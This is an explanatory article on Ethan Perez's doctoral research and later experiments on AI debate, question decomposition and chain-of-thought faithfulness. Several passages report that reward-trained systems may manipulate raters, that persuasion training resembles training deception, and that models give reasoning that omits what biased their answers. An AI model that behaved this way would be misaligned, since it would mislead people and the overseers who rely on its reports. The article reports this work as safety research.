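# Ethan Perez's doctoral research at New York University

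## The doctorate and the problem it addressed

Ethan Perez is an AI safety researcher who received his doctorate in computer science from New York University (NYU) in May 2022. He worked on natural language processing, which involves getting computers to read and write human language. Three of his doctoral papers cover programs that pick evidence to convince a judge (2019), a system that splits hard questions into simple ones (2020), and the limits of tuning a language model with only a few examples (2021). Later experiments in AI alignment, the effort to get AI systems to do what people want, took up all three ideas. Perez joined Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, as a research scientist in 2022, according to 80,000 Hours' profile *Ethan Perez*. He leads a team there that works on AI control and on resistance to inputs designed to make a model misbehave, according to *Ethan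 Perez*, a page from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. AI control means keeping AI systems from doing damage even if their goals are wrong.

Perez's two advisers were Kyunghyun Cho, an NYU professor known for early work on machine translation with neural networks, and Douwe Kiela, who worked at Facebook AI Research. Perez also spent time there, according to FAR.AI's biography *Ethan Perez*. The National Science Foundation and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave him fellowships. Open Philanthropy also paid for collaborators in his last year, and OpenAI gave him early access to its GPT-3 model. In the acknowledgements of his thesis, *Finding and Fixing Undesirable Behaviors in Pretrained Language Models* (2022), Perez singles out Geoffrey Irving, his mentor during an internship at DeepMind, and says that a paper by Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei inspired the work.

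### Next-word prediction as a proxy

A pretrained language model is a neural network that engineers first train to predict words in large amounts of text and then use for other tasks, with or without further training. The model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a probability based on the ones before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of a whole text $y$:

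$$p(y) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

Training adjusts the network to make $-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$ as small as possible. The sum is larger when the model gives a low probability to the token that actually came next, so reducing it means getting better at predicting human text. The text doesn't need labels, so the method can use much of the internet. BERT, the network behind several of the judges in Perez's 2019 paper, learned from a variant of this task in which it filled in hidden words.

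A user can get a summary from a model without further training by pasting in an article, adding "TL;DR" and letting the model continue the text. The text the user supplies is called the prompt. The alternative is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples of the task. Perez's 2019 paper used models fine-tuned to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage by giving each possible answer a probability.

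Training of this kind relies on a proxy objective, a goal that people train a system on because they cannot directly specify the one they want. Perez argues that people want true answers but don't always know what is true, so they train the model to answer as people do. A model that does this perfectly will repeat human misconceptions and will never be reliable on questions that people struggle with.

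Next-word prediction is the same kind of proxy, applied to a much larger body of text. It is often a reasonable one, since people wrote the text and it reflects some of their preferences. But people do not always write what they would want a machine to write. Perez gives the example of Reddit, whose threads are useful for training chatbots because they are conversations, but which also contain hate speech and sexually explicit posts. A model trained to assign high probability to such text will sometimes produce it. The consequences he lists include offensive jokes, leaked private data, hostile text about particular demographic groups, and difficulty steering a model through its prompt. Better prediction does not fix these problems, because they come from the training objective itself.

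### Debate and amplification

One solution is to have people rate the model's output and train it towards high ratings instead. That works as long as the raters can tell good output from bad. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) considered tasks where they can't, such as setting economic policy or designing a transit system. Waiting ten years to see how a transit system turned out would make learning very slow, so developers tend to use a short-term proxy. If they choose users' reported satisfaction, a system that maximises it may learn to make results look better than they are or to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

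Two 2018 proposals from OpenAI try to extend human judgement to such tasks. The one that inspired Perez is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) set out in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems each commit to an answer to the same question. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, but neither system has to defend a falsehood, and both may give the same answer. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie in this game, a claim that Irving and colleagues treat as empirical.

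Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. One system answers Alaska and the other Bali, and the judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. The first system objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never sees a full comparison of the two places. But if both sides play well, each raises its best objection, so whether that objection holds up is evidence about the ones nobody raised.

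Irving and colleagues use an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, to show how much debate could add to a judge's powers. Suppose the judge can only run quick (polynomial-time) checks. If a single system presents an answer, the judge can handle the class of problems called NP. With two debaters playing optimally, the same judge can handle PSPACE, the class of problems a computer could solve with a modest amount of memory, given unlimited time.

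For example, two debaters might dispute how many prime numbers there are up to some enormous limit. One claims a total, along with a subtotal for the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and the opponent says which. The first debater then splits that half, and so on, until the dispute is about a single number that the judge can test. Each round halves the range, so a range of $2^n$ numbers needs only about $n$ rounds.

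The analogy assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. In the original framework, the honest side may have to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols that let the honest side succeed in a polynomial number of steps, even when the dishonest side uses exponentially many. The protocols also cover systems that behave randomly, a case the 2018 paper had left open. These results do not establish whether people are good enough judges.

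The 2018 experiment didn't test that either. Two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit and revealed pixels one at a time to the judge, a small image classifier that saw nothing else. The honest program argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. Given six random pixels, the classifier was right 59.4% of the time; when the programs chose the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. Much of the gain came from requiring the dishonest program to name its false digit in advance. Without that rule, the honest program won only 74.4% of the six-pixel games and 59.7% of the four-pixel ones.

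The debaters in this game could choose which pixels to reveal, but they could not make any up. Perez's evidence agents work under a similar restriction, since they can only pick sentences from a passage to persuade the judge to choose their assigned answer. A debate in free-flowing language has no such restriction. Several of the worries that Irving and colleagues list are about human judges, who may believe what they already wanted to believe or lose track of a long argument. The three also concede that training a powerful system to be as convincing as possible sounds a lot like training it to deceive.

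The other proposal is amplification. In Christiano and colleagues' version, a person $H$ breaks a question that is too hard to answer alone into sub-questions. Copies of an AI system $X$ answer these, and the person combines the answers, with no opponent involved. To compare two transit designs, the person might ask which is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. The question about cost can be split again into construction, maintenance and disruption. Christiano and colleagues call this arrangement $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$, and $X$ learns by imitating the combined answers.

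At first $X$ answers at random, so the person and $X$ together can solve only what the person can solve alone. $X$ learns those simple answers. With its help the person can then answer slightly harder questions, $X$ learns those answers too, and the cycle repeats. To save human time, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines replies, and it generates most of the training data. The training uses no outside score. The way the person combines replies implicitly determines what counts as a good answer, including any value judgements.

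Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points. $X$ learned almost as fast as a model that trained on the correct answers. It needed only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the expert for each problem, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers. The expert, however, was a hand-written routine. As they acknowledge, the result doesn't show whether people can break up interesting real-world tasks, which the method depends on.

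Irving and colleagues regard debate and amplification as closely related, since both work through a tree of smaller questions that is too large for anyone to read in full. In amplification, a person or a model that imitates one has to think of the sub-question that exposes a weak point, whereas in debate an opponent has a strong incentive to look for it. Perez's 2019 paper is closer to debate. His 2020 paper is about question decomposition, which answers a hard question by combining the answers to simpler sub-questions.

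### How the thesis joins the papers

The thesis presents four papers out of chronological order, with publication dates of 2021, 2019, 2020 and 2022. Perez ends each of the first three chapters with a short retrospective that ties the paper to the problem of misaligned objectives. The argument that connects the papers therefore dates from 2022, and they were originally written for other reasons.

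The 2021 paper found that a few labelled examples are not enough to tell reliably whether a prompt will work. Perez sees this as a harm of using text prediction as a proxy objective, since sensitivity to small formatting details helps a model predict text but interferes with most other tasks. He then looks for a better training signal. Human ratings are too expensive to collect for every output, but one could train a model to predict them and use its scores instead. The risk is that a system trained to score well will learn to produce outputs that the predictor wrongly rates highly. The 2019 paper is somewhat reassuring, because sentences that programs had picked to convince a model usually convinced people as well.

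Retrieval-augmented generation is his example of such a signal in use. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) joins a retriever, which searches 21 million short passages of Wikipedia, to a generator, which writes an answer using the passages found. The retriever is trained without labels showing which passage to fetch. The system computes the probability of the correct answer $y$ to a question $x$ as $\sum_z p(z \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, z)$, where $z$ runs over the five or ten top-ranked passages, and training increases this probability. The retriever therefore learns to rank passages higher when they make the generator more likely to produce the correct answer. On one set of questions, training the retriever instead of keeping it frozen raised the share of exactly right answers from 41.2% to 44.0%. According to the thesis, Perez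 and Kiela had the initial idea, Perez devised the learning algorithm and built the first version, and Patrick Lewis ran the experiments and wrote most of the paper. In 2020 the case for the method was that language models make up facts and cannot easily update what they know. The thesis counts it as alignment work because the retriever learns from another language model's scores, whereas earlier retrievers learned from a rule of thumb about which document held the answer. That reading is generous, because training favors passages that help the generator reproduce the reference answers, and nobody asked people which passages they preferred. The retriever also started from an earlier one trained with such a rule of thumb.

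Training of this sort will still miss some bad behaviour, particularly on unusual or hostile inputs. To help developers find and fix these faults, the last of the four papers, which Perez led under Irving's supervision, therefore studies red teaming, the search for inputs that make a model behave badly. It uses one language model to write test questions for another.

Perez cites the 2020 decomposition paper in his thesis's conclusion but does not include it as a chapter. In the conclusion, he admits that the whole thesis rests on a "major assumption" that human evaluations are accurate. If they are not, a model that predicts them will learn the evaluators' mistakes and pass them on to whatever it trains. Perez thinks the assumption fails for many tasks, such as judging answers to philosophical questions and checking whether code is correct and secure, and he expects the problem to grow as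 systems take on harder work. He points to debate and decomposition as remedies, citing his own 2019 and 2020 papers alongside the original proposals, and adds that nobody had yet tested these ideas empirically in depth.

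## Choosing evidence to convince a judge, and the later debate experiments

In *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models* (2019), Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues tested whether the sentences their evidence agents picked to convince a judge model also convinced people. They used two sets of exam questions for Chinese students learning English. RACE has formal passages with four possible answers per question, and DREAM has dialogues with three. Teachers wrote the wrong answers to sound plausible, so an agent defending one had some chance of finding support. In early trials on SQuAD, a dataset in which the answer is a phrase from the passage, agents learned to convince the judge only of the correct answer.

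### How the agents pick sentences

Perez and colleagues first built several judges, each of which gives every possible answer a probability. The best used BERT-large, the larger of two versions of BERT, and answered 69.4% of RACE questions correctly. The simplest judges only measured how closely the words of the passage matched those of each answer, and they scored between 30% and 33%, compared with 25% for guessing.

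Each answer then gets its own agent. The agent for answer $i$ looks for the sentences that make the judge's probability of $i$ as high as possible when the judge sees only those sentences. Testing every combination would take too long, since a passage of 18 sentences has more than 262,000 of them, so the agent adds one sentence at a time. At step $t$ it picks

$$e_{i,t} = \underset{e'}{\arg\max}\; p_\phi\big(i \mid \{S(e')\} \cup E(i,t-1),\, Q,\, A\big)$$

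where $S(e')$ is a candidate sentence, $E(i,t-1)$ is the set the agent has already chosen, $Q$ is the question, $A$ is the list of answers and $p_\phi$ is the judge's probability. In words, the agent tries each sentence alongside its earlier choices and keeps the one that helps its answer most.

One RACE question asks what causes many big fires. The options are cigarettes, the fires themselves, dry grass and people's carelessness. The passage explicitly names carelessness, but it also mentions a lighted cigarette thrown from a car, a broken bottle lying on dry grass, and wet hay that heats up and bursts into flames. Each of the four agents found a sentence that, on its own, led the judge to choose that agent's answer. People who read only one agent's sentence were also swayed toward that agent's answer. When people read all four sentences but not the rest of the passage, they correctly chose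 carelessness.

A search agent tries every sentence on the judge. A learned agent is a BERT model trained to predict how the judge will react, so it can pick sentences without consulting the judge. Perez and colleagues trained three kinds. One predicts which sentence a search agent would choose, another predicts the judge's probability after each sentence, and the third predicts how much each sentence would change that probability. Training them doesn't require an answer key, because the judge's reactions supply the training data. Learned agents could also be expected to choose better evidence. Search will find any sentence that happens to sway the judge, even one that no human reader would accept, but a learned agent is less likely to pick such a sentence because its effect on the judge is hard to predict.

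Agents can also compete. In a free-for-all, every agent adds a sentence to a shared pool at the same time, based on the sentences already in it. The formula is the same, except that $E(i,t-1)$ becomes the pool of all the agents' earlier choices. In a round robin, the agents compete in pairs, and an answer's score is the judge's average probability for it across its pairings.

### What the evidence did for readers

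For the human tests, Perez and colleagues took 100 questions from each dataset. They collected five responses for each possible answer, from people who saw the question, the options and one sentence that the agent had picked. On RACE, the best learned agent was about as good as a person at picking persuasive sentences. People chose the agent's answer 42.0% of the time when they saw its sentence, compared with 41.6% when another person had picked the sentence and 25% when they saw no sentence.

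The average combines very different results for right and wrong answers. Without evidence, people chose the right answer 52.5% of the time, and a sentence from the best learned agent raised this to 74.6%. The same agent raised the share of people choosing a given wrong answer from 15.8% to 31.1%. One-sided evidence therefore misled some people, though most still rejected the wrong answer.

The learned agent also did better on RACE than the search agent that queried the same judge directly, which scored 38.4%. This fits the worry about the judge's quirks. On DREAM, which has a fourteenth as much training data, the two kinds of agent performed about equally.

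Perez and colleagues then let the agents compete in a free-for-all judged by a human. People read an average of 3.3 sentences instead of 18.2 on RACE, and 2.4 instead of 12.2 on DREAM. The table gives the percentage of questions they answered correctly.

| What people read | RACE | DREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Full passage | 82.3 | 93.0 |
| Sentences that people chose | 73.5 | 82.3 |
| Word-matching agents (fastText, answer only) | 73.2 | 77.3 |
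| Search agents querying BERT-large | 72.4 | 75.0 |
| Learned agents predicting the judge's probability | 71.6 | 77.8 |
| Search agents querying BERT-base | 69.9 | 83.8 |
| Sentences most similar to the question | 69.7 | 79.1 |
| Learned agents predicting the change in probability | 65.7 | 81.5 |
| Question and options only | 52.5 | 43.3 |

People kept about 90% of their accuracy while reading about a fifth of the text. But the best agent score on RACE came from simple word matching, which had made the worst judges. Choosing sentences by their similarity to the question, without using agents or the answers, gave 69.7%, better than three of the eight sets of agents. With only 100 questions, gaps of a few points may be noise. Still, the RACE results give little reason to think that the agents helped because they had learned to persuade a good judge. They may have helped just by showing people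 a relevant sentence for each answer.

The method did better on DREAM, where the BERT-base search agents beat question similarity by almost five points. The BERT-large agents scored below question similarity. Perez and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that these agents helped readers less because their persuasive skill favoured the truth less. In the one-sentence tests, they were better than the BERT-base agents at defending wrong answers (38.7% against 34.6%) and worse at defending right ones (79.4% against 82.5%).

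Competing agents helped models too. A judge trained only on short RACE passages, of about 10 sentences, scored 44.1% on passages of about 30 sentences. When it read only the sentences the agents picked in a round robin, it scored 50.2%. Random sentences gave 44.7%, so the gain didn't come just from having less to read. The word-matching agents again did best, though only slightly. A judge trained on all of RACE reached 60.0% with the full passage. Perez and colleagues also trained a judge on middle-school questions and tested it on high-school ones, where BERT-based search agents raised its accuracy from 50.7% to 53.0%.

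### Can the judge stand in for people?

In 2019 Perez and colleagues presented this work as a way to find the core of a question, save people reading and help models with harder material. Their related work section included a short paragraph on debate, which described evidence extraction as a form of debate in which agents support different stances. The comparison is fair because the agents share debate's adversarial structure, but they can't explain a sentence or answer an opponent's point.

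In his 2022 thesis, Perez gives the experiment a bigger role, as a test of whether a model of human preferences still matches people's judgments when another program maximizes its scores. His main reported result is that human evaluators "most often choose" the answer the agent was defending, and he concludes that models of human preferences show promise for training other models.

The results support a weaker claim. On RACE, people rejected even the best agent's answer 58% of the time, so "most often" holds there only when that answer was right. On DREAM, they accepted the best agent's answer 52.3% of the time. The comparison with evidence picked by people is the stronger part of Perez's case. Low acceptance of wrong answers isn't a failure in itself, since many wrong answers have no good evidence behind them and a good stand-in for people would reject them too.

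The model judges accepted the agents' answers more often than people did. On DREAM, when a search agent picked the sentence to convince the BERT-large judge, the judge chose the agent's answer 81% of the time and people chose it 52% of the time. For BERT-base, the figures were 75% and 50%. (The model figures cover the whole test set and the human ones 100 questions.) The learned agent that predicted BERT-base's probabilities convinced that judge only 62% of the time, but it convinced people just as often as the search agent did. Much of the search agent's extra success with the judge therefore didn't carry over to people. Perez worries about this failure in his retrospective, and here it appeared when the agent only searched through a dozen or so sentences.

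Perez and colleagues found an example of this themselves. A passage about Yueyang Tower, a Chinese landmark, mentions that it was once called South Tower. The agents for two false names found sentences that convinced the judge but did not support those names. When the judge saw all four agents' sentences together, it answered correctly. In another case the judge gave the right answer whatever sentence it read, apparently because the wording of the options revealed it. A judge that does this can score well on the exam without weighing the evidence.

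The thesis's description of the judge also doesn't match what the judge learned. Perez and colleagues trained it on the exam's correct answers and used people's preferences only when they tested the chosen sentences. The experiment is good evidence that persuasion partly carries over from models to people, but it doesn't show that a model's scores remain reliable once another system is heavily trained to raise them.

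### Arguments from human writers

The Yueyang example suggests that opposing evidence can protect a judge. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) went a step further and had human debaters explain their evidence in their own words. Perez was one of three joint first authors. The questions came from QuALITY, a dataset built mostly on science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Fourteen writers read the stories and argued for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three short quotations. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge picked their answer.

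The judges were 194 crowdworkers who had 90 seconds with each story. Some saw only the story, some also saw both sides' quotations, and some saw the story, the quotations and the arguments. Judges were most accurate with quotations and no arguments, and least accurate with the story alone. In a follow-up survey, those who said they read the quotations had done better, while reading the arguments made no difference. Pilot tests with limits between 60 and 120 seconds gave much the same accuracy, which suggests that the time limit does not explain these results.

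The quotations are close to what an evidence agent produces, so this result agrees with the 2019 finding that picking out relevant text helps people. Adding persuasive arguments to the quotations had no measurable effect. Parrish and colleagues suspected that this was because the two arguments were written separately, so neither pointed out the other's flaws.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested that suspicion, without Perez, in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They hired writers to attack the existing arguments, and gave 16 of the better judges from a pilot up to five minutes per judgement. Judges were right 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations, and 72.8% when they also saw the opening arguments. After a second round, which added rebuttals and more quotations, they were right 74.8% of the time without arguments and 72.2%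 with them. None of these differences was statistically significant. When the researchers changed the payments so that judges did best to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, about 13% of responses were wrong with or without arguments. The arguments weren't poor, since annotators rated them above 7 out of 10 on average.

### Language models as debaters

Two years later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), with Perez as last author, reported the opposite result on questions from the same dataset. Two language models read the story and argued for different answers over three rounds, quoting the text and criticising each other's arguments. The judge, a person or a weaker model, never saw the story, but a program checked which quotations were genuine. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, against 60% when they saw only the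 question and the options. For model judges the figures were 76% and 48%. With debate, judges were nearly as accurate as those who could read the story.

Khan and colleagues also measured each debater's persuasiveness by how often it got a judge to choose its answer. More persuasive debaters led to more accurate judges. Debate needs this pattern to work, and the 2019 agents didn't reliably show it.

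The results differ largely because the two groups measured different things. Parrish and colleagues' judges could look through the story, and the comparison group in the two-turn study also had the quotations, so the experiment isolated what arguments add to evidence. Khan and colleagues compared debate with having no evidence, so their gain of 28 points for human judges includes whatever the quotations contributed. Both results can be right, and together they suggest that debate is good at getting information to a judge who lacks it but seems to do little to improve on text the judge can already read.

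Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), found a similar split across a wider range of tasks. Debate beat having the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but results were mixed on tasks without that gap. Khan and colleagues' debaters were also models selected for persuasiveness, and they had more rounds to respond to each other. Those differences may matter too, though the null result with human rebuttals makes the extra rounds a less likely explanation than access to the text.

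Many of these studies also compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues unopposed for one answer. Judges have done worse with consultancy than with debate in several experiments, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many human errors to consultants who obscured the relevant evidence. Stronger consultants won more agreement and made judges less accurate, according to the review in *Confirmation bias* (2025). Similarly, in the 2019 work, one-sided evidence raised belief in wrong answers as well as right ones. But consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, because the consultant usually has to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusts it will be right only half the time. The same review cites critics who object to using consultancy as a benchmark.

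*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compared debate with ordinary consultancy and with a tougher baseline, in which the judge read two consultants who argued for opposite answers without responding to each other, much like the writers in the single-turn study. On easy questions, judges were 82.2% accurate with two consultants and 82.5% with debate. On hard questions, they were 56.7% accurate with a lone consultant, 62.0% with two and 65.7% with debate. Most of debate's advantage over a lone consultant thus came from hearing both sides. Judges were also equally accurate after one turn of debate and after two, which is more evidence that the lack of rebuttals wasn't the problem in 2022.

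### Results from 2025 and 2026

Reading-comprehension questions have clear answers, but few people care strongly about them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on factual claims about COVID-19, with judges who held either mainstream or sceptical beliefs. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%. Judges also abandoned correct beliefs less often with debate. This is one of the better results for debate with human judges, because these judges already had opinions, a problem that Irving and colleagues had raised in 2018.

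Language models playing the part of such judges reached a final accuracy of 78.5% after debate, compared with 70.1% for the people. This doesn't necessarily make the models good substitutes for people, because a model may already have known the facts about COVID-19 before the debate.

According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a 2025 comparison of four oversight games found that debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in skill between the overseer and the system it oversees. Success fell in all four games as the overseen system got stronger. The 2026 paper studies the use of debate that Perez had in mind in his thesis, where one model's scores train another. A weak judge sees a problem and a stronger model's answer, and in the debate condition it also sees a critic's case. The paper concludes that debate helps the weak judge give better rewards.

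*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) reports a less encouraging result for model judges. In five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 experiments with language models, people corrected their mistakes through debate, but weaker models didn't. The method accounts for what each judge believed beforehand, so a judge who already knew the answer doesn't count as a success for debate. Without that adjustment, the effect depended on which model was judging. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, a drop that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A developer who wants to replace human judges with a model would have to test that particular model first.

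## Splitting hard questions into simple ones, and later tests of model reasoning

Amplification only works if a person or a model can break a hard question into useful sub-questions. In 2020, systems that split questions mostly relied on human-written examples or hand-made rules. In *Unsupervised Question Decomposition for Question Answering*, Perez, Lewis and colleagues (2020) trained a model to split questions without either.

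Their first example is "What profession do H. L. Mencken and Albert Camus have in common?" This is a multi-hop question, meaning its answer needs facts from more than one place, since a paragraph about one of these writers is unlikely to cover the other. Systems of the time were much better at answering simple questions, such as what Mencken's profession was or who Camus was. The method splits the hard question into these two, answers them, and uses the answers to find the profession the two men share.

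### Learning to split questions without examples

The method needs a large supply of simple questions. Perez and colleagues started with 130,000 from SQuAD and 90,000 hard ones from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions are meant to require two Wikipedia paragraphs. They then searched Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, for sentences that began with a word like "who" or "what" or ended in a question mark, and used a small classifier to pick out those resembling questions in either dataset. This raised the number of simple questions to 10.1 million and the number of hard ones to 2.4 million.

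Next, a program pairs each hard question $q$ with two simple ones from the collection $S$:

$$(s_1, s_2) = \underset{s_1, s_2 \in S}{\arg\max}\; \big[\cos(q, s_1) + \cos(q, s_2) - \cos(s_1, s_2)\big]$$

Here $\cos$ measures how similar two questions are, based on the words they contain. A pair scores well if both questions resemble the hard one, but loses points if they resemble each other. Without that penalty, the program might choose two questions about Mencken and none about Camus. Comparing every pair would take too long, so the program first shortlists the 1,000 simple questions closest to $q$. It also replaces names in the retrieved questions with names from $q$ where it can.

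The retrieved pairs of sub-questions are often poor. For the question of whether the band Coldplay and the singer Pierre Bouvier come from the same country, one retrieved sub-question was "Where are the french alps?" Perez and colleagues therefore used a technique from machine translation instead of training their main model to reproduce the pairings. The technique trains a model to translate between two languages without any example translations. They treated hard questions as one language and pairs of simple questions as the other.

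The training has two parts, which run at the same time. In denoising, a program hides, deletes and shuffles some of the words in a text, and the model learns to restore the original. This teaches it what hard questions and pairs of simple questions normally look like. In back-translation, the model writes a hard question from a pair of simple ones, then learns to recover the original pair from it. If it combined the Mencken and Camus questions into something clumsy, it would learn to produce the two original questions from the clumsy version. It also does this in reverse, turning a hard question into a pair and learning to recover the hard question. The model's mistakes therefore end up in the inputs and not in the text it learns to produce.

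Perez and colleagues had no correct decompositions to check against, so they decided when to stop training by measuring how well a hard question could be reconstructed after being split into sub-questions. A model could get a perfect score by copying the question, so they penalized outputs in which a sub-question contained every word of the original.

Two copies of RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, answer the sub-questions together. They search the ten paragraphs, eight of them irrelevant, that come with each HotpotQA question, and return the whole sentence that contains the answer. Another RoBERTa model combines these sentences with the original question, all ten paragraphs and the sub-questions to give the final answer. For the Mencken question, it would ideally have one sentence about each man and look for an occupation that appears in both.

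### Where the improvement came from

The table shows F1 scores, which measure the word overlap between the system's answer and the correct answer on a scale up to 100. In the multi-hop set, other researchers added misleading paragraphs to detect models that rely on shortcuts. The out-of-domain set has a new selection of irrelevant paragraphs.

| Source of sub-questions | Original | Multi-hop | Out-of-domain |
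|---|---|---|---|
| No sub-questions | 77.0 | 65.2 | 67.1 |
| Random simple questions, used directly | 78.4 | 70.9 | 70.7 |
| Similar simple questions, used directly | 78.9 | 72.4 | 72.0 |
| Model trained on random pairs | 79.8 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| Model trained on similar pairs | 80.1 | 76.2 | 77.1 |
| Earlier supervised and hand-built method | 79.8 | 76.3 | 77.7 |

The trained model did about as well as the earlier method, which needed human examples and rules built around more than 50 keywords. But random sub-questions gave 5.7 of the 11 points gained on the multi-hop set. Once the model was trained, random pairs also led to almost the same scores as careful pairs.

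Perez and colleagues tested this by varying what the recombining model received. On the original set, the model scored 76.9 with sub-questions but no answers, no better than with no sub-questions at all. Adding only the short answers gave 77.8, and adding the full sentences gave 80.1. With the sentences but not the sub-questions, the model scored 80.2, so the wording of the sub-questions didn't help it. As Perez and colleagues also conclude, the sub-questions helped by leading the answering models to useful sentences. That probably explains some of the gain from random questions too, if the answering models tend to pick out relevant sentences even when the question is bad.

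Other results are consistent with this. Sub-questions raised scores by 3 points on questions that a system could answer from a single paragraph, with nothing to combine. The largest gain, from 73.8 to 80.1, came on questions that compare two things. Replacing the answering models with much weaker ones barely changed the final score (79.9 instead of 80.1), perhaps because a model can get an answer wrong and still return the right sentence.

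The 2020 paper also suggests that sub-questions could help explain why a system gives an answer. When asked whether Annie Morton or Terry Richardson was older, the system found two sentences, one about Morton, a model born in 1970, and one about Terry Richardson, an English footballer born in 1999. It answered Morton. The question was probably about the fashion photographer Terry Richardson, born in 1965, and a reader can see from the two sentences where the system went wrong. However, the recombining model also had the ten paragraphs, so it could have reached its answer without using those sentences. The paper didn't test for this in individual cases.

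### Measuring the value of sub-questions in bits

Several papers from 2019 had questioned whether HotpotQA needed decomposition. In *Rissanen Data Analysis*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) tried to settle the question with a different measure. They call a capability, such as answering sub-questions, useful for a dataset if it reduces the length of the shortest program that can produce the correct labels from the inputs. No general method can find that program, so they estimate its length with minimum description length, an idea from the information theorist Jorma Rissanen.

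Suppose Alice and Bob both have a list of questions, but only Alice has the answers, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. They start with identical untrained models. An answer to which the model gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, so likely answers are cheap and surprising ones are expensive. After each answer, both of them train their models on everything sent so far, which makes later answers cheaper. The total is

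$$L(y_{1:N} \mid x_{1:N}) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} -\log_2 p_{\theta_n}(y_n \mid x_n)$$

where $x_n$ is a question, $y_n$ is its answer, and $\theta_n$ stands for the model after it has learned from the earlier answers.

Without answers to sub-questions, a model answering four questions with four possible answers each might give the correct answers probabilities of 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Encoding those answers would take 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 7 bits. With the sub-answers, the model might learn faster and give probabilities of 1/4, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/2, which would take 5 bits, or 2 fewer. The last probability is 1/2 in both cases, so a test at the end of training would show no difference.

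Retraining after every answer is too slow for a real dataset, so Perez and colleagues sent the answers in nine blocks of increasing size and retrained between blocks. They first checked the method on computer-generated questions about images, such as whether a picture contains more cubes than spheres. Giving the model the two counts shortened the description, as expected.

For HotpotQA, they marked at most two paragraphs in the input that contained answers to sub-questions. Every source of sub-questions shortened the description. For a network without pretraining, the sources from least to most useful were the raw retrieved questions, a model trained directly to imitate them, the 2020 system, and a model trained on sub-questions from GPT-3. Marking the two paragraphs that the dataset lists as relevant worked best. GPT-3 had needed only a few examples to write its sub-questions, so within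 a year a general language model had overtaken the system built for the task.

A pretrained network benefited less. Sub-questions helped it most in the middle of training, after it had grasped the task but before it could manage without them. Perez and colleagues argue that this partly explains the earlier doubts, because some of those studies had only looked at performance after training on the whole dataset. This is a good answer to the claim that decomposition is useless on HotpotQA. But the experiment again measured the value of knowing which paragraphs to read, and doesn't show that the model reasoned from one sub-answer to the next. (Perez later used minimum description length to choose prompts.)

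The same paper tested explanations on 10,000 examples of a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Human-written explanations shortened the description, but marking the important words in the sentences shortened it more.

### Does the written reasoning match the answer?

By 2023, language models could split hard questions into simpler ones and answer those when prompted. They could also write out their reasoning step by step before answering, which researchers call chain of thought. This seems to offer a way to check a model's work, but only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning it reflects how the model reached its answer. Earlier experiments had given reasons to doubt that it was. Models often kept the same answer after researchers cut their reasoning short, and they justified biased answers without mentioning the bias.

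Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), with Perez as last author, tested whether answering sub-questions makes a model's stated reasoning more faithful in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. They gave 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four datasets, including HotpotQA, to a model built on the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3. They compared ordinary chain of thought with two kinds of decomposition. In one, the model wrote sub-questions and answers in a single stretch of text. In the other, called factored decomposition, it answered each sub-question in a separate conversation that did not contain the original question.

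One question is whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. With factored decomposition, the model lists sub-questions and answers them in separate conversations, which gives the dates 1996 and 2004. It can use these answers in later sub-questions and repeat the process until it has enough information. It then receives the original question again, along with all the sub-questions and answers, and makes its choice.

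Nobody can observe a model's real reasoning directly, so Radhakrishnan and colleagues used indirect tests. They cut the reasoning off at different points to see how much the model needed to reach the same answer. They also inserted a mistake into one step, had the model rewrite the later steps, and checked whether the final answer changed. In a third test, the user suggested a wrong answer. If accuracy fell but the reasoning never mentioned the suggestion, the reasoning had left out something that influenced the answer.

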